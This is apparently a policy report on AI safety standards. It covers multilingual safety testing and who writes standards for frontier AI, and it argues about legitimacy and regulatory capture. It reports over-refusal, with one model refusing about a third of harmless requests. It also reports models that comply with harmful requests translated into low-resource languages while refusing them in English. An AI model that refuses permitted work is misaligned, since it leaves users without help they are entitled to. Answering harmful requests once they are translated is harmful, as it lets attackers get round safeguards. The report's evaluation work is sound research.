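Anthropic's 94.67 per cent is an average over Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If the languages counted equally and the model failed 3 per cent of the time in six of them, it could fail 19 per cent of the time in the seventh and get about the same score. *Section 8*, an online summary of the results for an earlier Anthropic model, provides some evidence against a gap that large, since it reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. The languages that Anthropic left out are a bigger concern, since none of the seven is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa. Coverage has improved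 since August 2025, however, when Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gave a harmless rate of 98.76 per cent from a shortened round of tests in English only.

A model's safety can differ even between languages of the same region. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers. The rate of safe answers varied by more than 17 per cent between languages, and identical prompts led to the same safety judgement across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. The low agreement may be less alarming than it looks. If agreement means the same judgement in all 12 languages, a model that gave safe answers 85 per cent of the time in each, with failures falling at random, would reach only about 14 per cent. The variation in safe answers is better evidence that some speakers get less protection than others.

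### Official tests in many languages

In 2025, government AI safety institutes and similar offices ran a joint test through their international network. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human raters judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

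On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all came within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Results were weakest for attempts to get round safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so the choice of model could matter more to a Kenyan user than the choice of language. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative, because they rest on one run per language and few raters.

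The exercise also showed that an answer that is safe in one country may not be safe in another. The Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some of the prompts no longer described misuse.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had earlier used local experts to look for problems that translated prompts might miss. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 in which 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias. They wrote prompts as ordinary users rather than as attackers. Trained annotators confirmed 1,335 cases of bias, 86.1 per cent of which appeared after a single prompt.

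Of the confirmed cases, 69.4 per cent were in regional languages and 30.6 per cent in English. These shares don't show how often the models failed in each language. If the experts had also made 69.4 per cent of their attempts in regional languages, the models would have shown bias at the same rate in those languages as in English. IMDA acknowledges that the experts' language skills affected the split. So the exercise is good evidence that everyday questions can bring out bias in many languages, but weaker evidence about how much worse the models are outside English.

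### What has changed in 2026

In 2023, researchers found that a model might refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language, especially one with little text online. Some models still have this weakness, while others have almost lost it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models with 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 complied with none of the English requests but with 13.7 per cent of the translations. Llama 3.3 complied with 13.0 per cent in English and only 5.3 per cent in translation. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested complied with at most 0.5 per cent of either. On the English requests alone, Olmo would have ranked joint first of the eight for safety and Llama last, but Olmo ranked last on the translations.

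The strongest commercial models now do well even in languages with much less data. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. It used about 2,000 prompts per language, half harmful and half harmless, which were based on local situations and checked by native speakers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded a sample of each model's answers. The table gives some of the scores out of 100.

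| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between English and the African languages is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.6 Luna may have benefited from a grader made by the same company, though Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the grades. Small open models have the largest gaps, which is worrying for poorer users. These models run on modest hardware, so a clinic or school without much money may well choose one.

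Extra training can narrow these gaps. *AfriGuard* trained a small open model, Tiny Aya Earth, on its prompts and suitable answers, which raised the model's score for telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. It also trained a separate filter with 270 million parameters, which performed about as well as some models up to thirty times its size.

### When a broken answer counts as a safe one

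GPT-OSS 20B does badly in the table, but Neuwinger and colleagues found that it complied with only 0.4 per cent of translated harmful requests, one of the best results in their study. The two teams used different prompts and languages, which may explain part of the contrast. Their measures also differed. Neuwinger's team counted a failure only when a model gave harmful help, while the African study's team also checked whether the answer was appropriate and made sense. The African team found that models often failed to help with a harmful request because their replies were garbled, not because they had identified the request as harmful.

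A safety test made up entirely of harmful requests would give a model a better score for being bad at Hausa, because a garbled answer to a question about making a weapon harms no one. But a garbled answer can do a lot of harm when a mother asks how much paracetamol to give a baby, and such a test would not detect this.

A model that refuses too much also scores well on such a test. In the same study by Neuwinger's team, GPT-OSS 20B refused 31.8 per cent of the harmless requests, and Qwen3.5 refused 3.5 per cent. The true rates may be lower, since human raters agreed that only 65 per cent of these requests were harmless. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can reject nearly all harmful requests and still answer most harmless ones.

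Translating English tests is a poor way to find these problems. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that some harms change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss content that local people would recognise as harmful. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason for the failures. It finds that models' internal representations of harmful requests in less-resourced languages are only weakly connected to those of the English requests on which developers did most of the safety training. This correlation does not prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

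### Which harms to test for

A model can get a perfect score on a safety test and still harm people in ways the test doesn't cover. Anthropic checks for social bias with a standard American set of questions about age, race, gender, disability and similar attributes. Claude Opus 5 got 100 per cent of the ambiguous questions right, but the set does not cover caste. When IMDA asked its experts to choose the most important kinds of bias in their countries, those from India added caste. IMDA's report calls most AI testing today "Western-centric". IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next exercise, in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested for leaks of private data.

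Some harms do not show up in a model's answers. Anthropic says it works only with data-labelling platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that its contracts include standards for workers' wellbeing. To verify this, an inspector would have to look at payslips and talk to the workers, because questioning Claude could not confirm it.

Testers have limited time and money, so someone has to decide which harms come first. Frontier developers tend to reserve their firmest rules for catastrophes. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for dangers such as a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also tests for loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. For self-harm, bias and elections, its system card mostly reports scores and compares them with earlier models' scores.

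There is a good case for putting global catastrophe first. A catastrophe could kill people in every country, and nobody could undo it afterwards, but a health ministry that discovers bad medical advice can warn the public and withdraw the system. Countries also disagree less about biological weapons than about what counts as offensive speech, which makes a common standard more feasible. Preventing catastrophe could also save more lives. If a disaster would kill 800 million people, tests that cut its chance by 0.1 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Better checks on medical advice that prevented 20,000 deaths a year for ten years would save 200,000.

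That comparison depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the tests cut the chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, they would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and the medical checks would be the better choice. Critics can fairly ask why uncertain disasters should take priority over harms that are already happening. Part of the reason may be that people in rich countries set the priorities. They have doctors, courts and banks that refund stolen money, so a chatbot's everyday failures harm them less, and catastrophe is a large part of what they still have to fear. Someone whose only medical adviser is a chatbot might rank the dangers differently.

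A system that fails equally often in two places, and so gets the same test score in both, can also do more damage in the poorer one. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to 1,000 people in each of two cities. In the richer city, nine in ten check with a pharmacist, so 100 people take the dose. In the poorer city, only one in ten can check, so 900 people take it.

The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests, because language gaps are also a catastrophic risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, warns that safety training can weaken in less-resourced languages and in prompts that mix languages. If a safeguard against weapons fails in one language, anyone with a translation tool might exploit it, and the victims could live anywhere. People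 who prioritize preventing catastrophes therefore have their own reason to fund tests in Amharic, but that reason doesn't extend to tests for caste bias or wrong doses.

The case for prioritizing catastrophic risks is strongest for binding limits on frontier models, where one failure could affect everybody, but it does not justify leaving out local harms. A system that has passed only tests for catastrophic risks may be safe for humanity as a whole and still be unsafe for a particular patient, so a standard meant to protect everyone must also include tests for local harms.

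### What a standard could require

A standard could require developers to report results for each language separately. In the earlier example, the chatbot's overall failure rate of 1.95 per cent would be reported as 1 per cent for most users and 20 per cent for the rest, and buyers in the second group would know to look elsewhere. The standard could also limit the failure rate in the worst-served language, which would apply the idea of giving priority to the worst off. If the limit were 5 per cent, the chatbot would not pass, however well it did in English.

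Developers could meet such a limit by making the chatbot refuse almost everything in Hausa. The standard would also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests and a separate count of garbled answers. Local speakers should write at least some of the prompts, since translated prompts don't cover local harms.

A limit on the failure rate in every language would be unfair to good models if testers used small samples. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent. If a model answers 150 prompts in a language without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit in that language. But a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of answering all 150 without a failure, and practically no chance of repeating that in dozens of languages. If testers used 3,000 prompts per language and allowed at most 46 failures, the same model would have an almost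 90 per cent chance of passing in each of 58 languages. A model that failed 2 per cent of the time in one language would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing in that language.

That would mean 174,000 answers. If three people each spent two minutes rating every answer and earned $15 an hour, the rating would cost $261,000 per model. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a university team in Nairobi that wanted to release a small Kiswahili model might not be able to, even if it had to test only a few languages. Writing the prompts and finding qualified raters would add to the cost, and IMDA describes human testing as very resource-intensive.

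Automated graders are cheaper than human raters but not yet accurate enough to replace them. In the safety institutes' joint test, the automated grader disagreed with human raters on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. A grader that is wrong 5 per cent of the time cannot reliably show that a model fails less than 2 per cent of the time. Automated graders could still handle the easy cases and leave the doubtful ones to people.

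For most of the world's languages, money alone would not be enough. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines which African languages are ready to be included in safety tests. Of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, it ranks only 58, the number used in the calculation above. It concludes that the rest first need basic support, such as text collections and standard tests of language ability. A standard that required a pass in every language would be impossible to meet. A more realistic one could require full tests in each language that the developer advertises or that many of its customers use, and a clear "untested" label for all others.

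Even under this rule, a developer that expects to fail in Wolof might stop advertising support for the language, which would leave Wolof speakers with an untested system or none. Publishing results by language would also show attackers which languages have the weakest safeguards. For tests on weapons and cyberattacks, developers could give the detailed figures to a safety institute in confidence and publish only whether every language met the limit. For tests on medical advice, users have more to gain from the figures than attackers do, so developers should publish them in full.

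## Who writes the standards

A test for chatbots is more likely to cover Hausa or caste if someone who knows about them helps to write it. The argument that safety standards can secure shared benefits assumes that everyone helps to write the standards and that they serve everyone, but no body that writes them, or plans to, comes close to including everyone. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds great ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should be in charge. Several rival groups have put themselves forward, and they differ in who gets a vote, who funds them and whom they leave out.

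### The international committee

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee, SC 42, in 2017 to write their AI standards, including ISO 42001. Its members are national standards bodies, many of them private organisations, and each participating member has one vote. About 40 of ISO's roughly 170 national members participate. Another two or three dozen observe, which lets them comment on drafts. Most countries therefore have no vote in the committee, although full members of ISO can vote on a draft once it is nearly finished.

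ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, as SC 42's secretariat. A secretariat has no extra vote and must act neutrally, but it circulates drafts and organises meetings. In June 2026, ANSI announced in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* that a US committee it accredits is developing a framework for the risks of frontier AI, with places for industry, government, academia and civil society. If the United States later offers that framework to SC 42, other countries will start from an American draft.

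National standards bodies pay dues, but much of the cost of writing a standard is the experts' time, which their employers usually cover. A large company can send engineers who already work on AI, while a lecturer from Dhaka may struggle to pay for the flight to a meeting.

Outside organisations can send experts to SC 42 and comment on its work, but they cannot vote. ISO lists 29 such organisations, including Consumers International, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum. At least ten are European, such as MedTech Europe and the European Trade Union Confederation. None is a regional organisation for Africa, Asia or Latin America.

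### The European committee

JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards that can carry legal weight under the EU AI Act. Once the European Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that conforms to it meets the matching parts of the Act. The national standards bodies of 34 European countries hold the formal votes, which are weighted by population, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. A Kenyan firm that sells in Europe may find a JTC 21 standard the easiest way to comply with the Act, but Kenya has no vote on it. American and Chinese companies can take part through their European subsidiaries.

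Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55 per cent of JTC 21's roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies. Far fewer came from civil society. The membership matters because these experts write the text that countries later vote on. Company engineers often disagree with one another, though. A German maker of medical scanners, for example, may want strict rules for the AI models it buys from an American supplier. The EU pays for some consumer, labour and environmental groups to take part, but they have no vote.

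JTC 21 has also been slow, and missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. That October, CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication after one successful ballot, without the usual final vote. So even a committee with formal votes may skip some of them when it is behind schedule.

### Safety institutes, the UN and China

AI safety institutes cannot adopt international standards, but their test methods can become the first drafts of those standards. Taxpayers fund the institutes, and a country needs an institute or a similar office to take part. OpenAI wants to build on the institutes of ten countries besides the United States. Eight of the ten on Constantin's list are high-income countries, and the other two are Kenya and India.

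*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) evaluates three possible groups: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety; the United States and China, perhaps with other signatories; and a globally inclusive group. The Seoul signatories were the EU and ten high-income countries, so a group limited to them would leave out Kenya, which has taken part in joint tests by AI safety institutes, and China, which has some of the world's leading AI developers.

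Every country has a seat in the UN's Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot adopt a technical standard or make a developer follow one. The UN's scientific panel summarises evidence and does not prescribe policy. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. When the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. Only Paraguay and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against.

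In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to help poorer countries build AI capacity, which many of them may want more than a vote on test methods. But the host of a new organisation often pays much of the early cost and supplies many of the staff, which gives it influence over the agenda. Poorer countries could therefore face much the same problem in Shanghai as in a committee run from Washington.

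### Three American plans from autumn 2026

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules, is funded by its members' fees and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator. Hassabis thought industry would have to provide most of the AI body's funding.

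OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, objected and accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

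The plan has since become less like FINRA. Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It is unclear how the body would enforce these standards. FINRA can put a broker out of business because US law requires most brokers to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the new authority and keep selling its models. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so it was not overdue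 as of early December.

On 21 September, OpenAI proposed voluntary standards rather than licences. Its proposal gives governments a larger role, since the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the work. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the process to consult independent experts, academics, and developers of both open and closed models, and to favour no company, country or business model. Being consulted would give these groups less power than a vote, and OpenAI's list does not mention trade unions, consumers or countries without an institute. Besides incident reports, the standards would cover how to measure AI's part in developing its successors and when people must review automated research. On 30 November, OpenAI was still proposing shared thresholds for others to agree on.

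The third plan is further along. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed a commitment at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, a team to run them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text allows that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央广网, 2026), from a Chinese state broadcaster, adds that the companies will meet regularly to work on standards and industry norms, and that the commitment lists no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to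 voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October, a task force under four officials began work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

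On 3 December, the White House published dates for the six companies. By 31 December, each must form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, an auditor may end up checking a company against standards that the company wrote.

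News of a British agreement came a day later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had signed ten principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited those involved to a meeting in Scotland.

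The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who decides | Who pays | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Members' dues and experts' employers | Most countries |
| JTC 21 | European standards bodies, partly by population | The same, with EU money for some groups | Countries outside Europe |
| Safety institutes | Governments that have an institute | Taxpayers | Most low- and middle-income countries |
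| UN Dialogue and panel | All governments in the Dialogue, 40 individuals on the panel | UN budget and voluntary contributions | No country, but neither writes standards |
| Planned industry authority | Three US companies so far | Mostly industry | Other countries and the public |
| White House commitment | Six US companies, alongside the US government | The companies | Other countries and the public |

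### Which countries are ready to take part

A seat on a standards body is of limited use to a country that cannot judge what the other members propose. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August. Its 22 indicators covered six areas, including laws, institutions and technical evaluation. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker at testing systems, verifying compliance and holding developers to account. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

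With this method, a government that has a well-written strategy but no one to carry it out may look better prepared than it is, and one that tests models in secret may look less prepared. Chinese institutions did most of the writing, but a Cambridge researcher helped lead the work, and the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa contributed. The World Internet Conference warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking or to draw conclusions about countries outside the sample. But if the sample leans towards countries that are active in AI, the other 170 or so are probably less prepared.

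Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence, although most of the countries in their "Global Majority" were not included. They attribute part of this exclusion to the concentration of skilled people, universities and computing power in a few countries. By their count, about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy in July 2025.

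The African Union's 2024 strategy suggests what such countries might add to a standard. According to Okolo and Raji, the risks it lists include electronic waste, the threat data centres pose to water supplies, and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. An African delegate might well agree that biological weapons and loss of control come first, but would probably still have included water supplies.

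### A say for everyone affected

If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an AI disaster that would kill one person in ten in every country, a country of 30 million people that builds no frontier AI can expect an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Its citizens cannot vote out the American or Chinese officials who decide how much risk to allow, and they hold no shares in the companies that build frontier AI.

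According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which gives these 30 million people a strong claim to take part. Neither the White House commitment nor the planned industry authority satisfies this principle, however good their standards turn out to be. SC 42 does better, at least if the country joins. The country would then have one of 40 votes, or 2.5 per cent, with less than 0.4 per cent of the world's people. But giving each country one vote makes people's voting weight very unequal, since each person in India would have about a fiftieth of the weight of each person in this country.

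The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the group decides. If a committee decides to test only in English, for example, it affects Hausa speakers by leaving them out. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everyone on Earth. In 2010, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested a more practical version, in which people have power in proportion to their stake. On their view, our country deserves a substantial say in how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, but hardly any in the file format of an incident report.

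A narrower principle gives a say only to those who must obey a rule. Even on this principle, people in a country without AI developers have a claim to a say in safety standards if WTO rules lead the country to adopt SC 42's text as its law for medical devices. Safety standards bind developers, but that law would make the country's people subject to the standard too.

Neither principle guarantees that a government will represent all its people, so a rule that counts only countries can leave out minorities within each. In Singapore's tests, Indian specialists added caste to the list of biases to look for, which a government delegate might not have done.

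### Legitimacy from results

The main alternative is to judge standard-setters by what they achieve. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. Few passengers ask who voted on the rules for aircraft engines, because planes rarely crash. On this view, our country should accept standards from six American companies if those standards protect its people better than any realistic alternative.

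This is a reasonable argument where people can see the results. A health ministry can count wrong doses before and after a standard takes effect, but a country cannot judge protection from catastrophes this way. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.1 per cent under good standards and 0.5 per cent under poor ones, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 99 per cent and 95 per cent respectively. After ten such years, the country would have almost no evidence of which kind of standards it had, and it would have to trust the experts' own account of their work.

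Expertise in machine learning also cannot settle every question in a standard. Engineers can estimate, for example, that one more month of testing would cut a risk by a tenth. But whether that is worth delaying a model that could help doctors depends on who bears the risk and who is waiting for medical care.

Much of the expertise also belongs to the companies that the standards would constrain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants developers' knowledge to inform the rules, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It wants government to make the final decisions. That would address Americans' concern that companies would write rules in their own favor, but it would not give people in other countries a say.

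The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a mixed test for global institutions in 2006. An institution should respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, follow its own rules, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it. This test seems more useful for AI than either principle alone, because it requires neither a world vote on every clause nor blind trust. For our country, it would mean a say over which harms to test for and how much risk to accept, access to the test results, and a way to object. Experts could decide how many test prompts to use. The White House commitment would need considerable changes to meet the test, since it sends the auditors' findings to a committee of the company's own board.

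### Speed, trust and compliance

Small groups are usually faster. The six companies at the White House gave themselves about three months to hire auditors, while an ISO standard often takes around three years, so a standard for frontier models could be out of date by the time ISO publishes it. Small groups can also discuss details of weapons or security flaws that should not be shared with 170 delegations.

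A larger group may still reduce risk more if it wins wider compliance. For example, the chance of an AI disaster might be 1 per cent a year without standards, and developers who follow a standard might cut their part of the risk by 80 per cent. If a small group finishes its standard in one year and developers responsible for 60 per cent of the risk follow it, the yearly chance falls to 0.52 per cent. If a wider group takes three years but developers responsible for 90 per cent of the risk comply, it falls to 0.28 per cent. If we simply add up the yearly chances, the wider group's standard leads to less total risk only over periods longer than seven years.

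In this example, the best option is to apply the small group's text until the wider group's is ready. The yearly chances then add up to 4 per cent over ten years, compared with 5.68 per cent with the small group alone and 4.96 per cent with the wider group alone. The temporary text could become permanent, because companies will already have built their systems around it. An expiry date would help, though the companies might lobby to extend it.

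These totals depend on the assumption that inclusion improves compliance, which is still largely a guess for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an agreement that included every American and Chinese developer and no one else might cut the risk more than one with 150 countries but no Chinese companies. If so, whether China takes part matters more than how many countries join.

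Countries without AI developers can make a standard more effective. They buy AI, and their ministries may be more willing to put a standard into contracts if their own experts helped write it and can vouch for it. These countries may also distrust a standard from the AI companies' home country, especially after the United States voted against the UN panel. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. A week later, the White House chose a commitment among American companies.

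### What a vote is worth

Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 objections are enough to block a draft, so one country's objection decides the result only when exactly ten of the other 39 also object. If each of those 39 approves nine drafts in ten, independently of the rest, that happens about once in 330 ballots.

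A vote against a draft standard counts only if it comes with technical reasons, so a country without specialists may be able only to agree or abstain. By the time of the ballot, experts in working groups have spent months choosing the definitions and tests. A new project usually needs several countries that will each supply an expert, so a government that wants a standard on AI and water use needs partners as well as a good case.

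Voting let countries delay Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, and force some changes, but four countries that objected could not stop it from becoming a standard. ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology, SC 42's parent, put the format to a ballot in 2007, only shortly after several countries had become voting members. The format failed, with support from 53 per cent of participating members and objections from 26 per cent of all voters, just over the limit. Microsoft's side then had to deal with thousands of comments, and in 2008 enough countries changed their votes for the format to pass. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed because they thought it had gone through improperly, but ISO and IEC rejected their appeals.

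Poorer countries could get more from their votes by sharing experts. A team of five specialists at $100,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, which few small standards bodies could afford alone, but eleven countries could split the cost at about $45,000 each. The team could join the working groups early, when the text is still easy to change, and write the technical reasons that an objection needs. In a ballot of 40 countries, those eleven could block any draft that ignored the team's advice by voting together.

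## Whose interests the standards serve

A standard can make AI safer and also make money for the companies that helped write it. Economists have studied this problem for decades in industries such as trucking, coal and alcohol. They explain how a rule with a good purpose can favour a few firms, and why that alone does not make it a bad rule.

### How a safety rule can favour the firms behind it

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The American economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms often seek regulation rather than resist it, because only a government can keep competitors out by law. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to four companies. Each customer loses $2, too little to justify writing to a politician, while each company gains $25 million and can afford lobbyists. The companies also know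 more about the technology than officials do, so officials turn to them for data and even for drafts of the rules. Capture can therefore happen without bribery or any plan to deceive.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways faced less competition from trucking, and where the roads were better. So both politics and engineering influenced the limits, and the same is probably true of AI standards.

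A company may even support a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose a safety standard costs every AI developer $1 million a year, and each developer charges its customers $100 a year. The standard costs a large developer with 10 million customers 10 cents per customer, while a small rival with 50,000 customers pays $20 per customer. If the rival raises its price to $120 or closes, the large developer can charge more. A $1 increase would bring in up to $10 million a year, ten times what the standard costs it.

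In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company similarly alleged that large mines had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers, so high wages would hurt them less.

Self-interested firms often have sincere allies. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers supported the same laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists wanted people to drink less, and the bootleggers wanted to sell illegal alcohol without competition from the stores. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while pleasing the bootleggers. In AI, a researcher who fears a catastrophe and a company that hopes to shut out rivals might support the same safety test. One person can also have both motives, which makes it hard to sort supporters into the two groups.

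### What compliance costs a small developer

If both developers in the example keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the $1 million bill takes 1 per cent of the large one's profit and turns the small one's $500,000 profit into a $500,000 loss. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, warn that repeated full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. Four updates a year, each with a $1 million evaluation, would cost the small developer 80 per cent of its revenue and the large one 0.4 per cent.

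Customers may end up paying for this. Suppose the small developer sells a health assistant in Twi, a Ghanaian language, to 2,000 clinics for $2,500 a year each. To cover the cost of meeting the standard, it would have to charge each clinic another $500. If the clinics cannot pay, the developer may close, and a large company may not find Twi profitable enough to replace it. Those clinics would then have no assistant, so the standard would not protect anyone in them.

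Certification is part of the cost. A developer has to pay the auditor, and in a country without a qualified auditor it may also have to pay for the auditor's flights and hotels. Its staff have to write the documents that the auditor reads. A large company may have a compliance department for this, but in a company of ten people the engineers will probably do it.

Developers often have to buy the text of the standard as well. ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies charge for their documents to fund their work. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that this becomes hard to defend when a standard in effect becomes part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in free access to such standards, and ISO and IEC have gone to court to resist it. The price is a small part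 of a developer's costs, since ten documents at $200 each would come to $2,000, compared with $1 million for compliance. But it may stop a patients' group or a journalist from checking what a standard requires, and they are more likely than a competitor to notice that it leaves out a harm.

Standards can also save small developers money. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a developer that complies with the EU AI Act without using a recognised standard must defend its own method in detail. If that defence cost $3 million in lawyers and experts, a standard that cost $1 million would save the developer $2 million. Whether a standard saves money therefore depends on whether the alternative is no rule at all or a law that every firm must interpret for itself.

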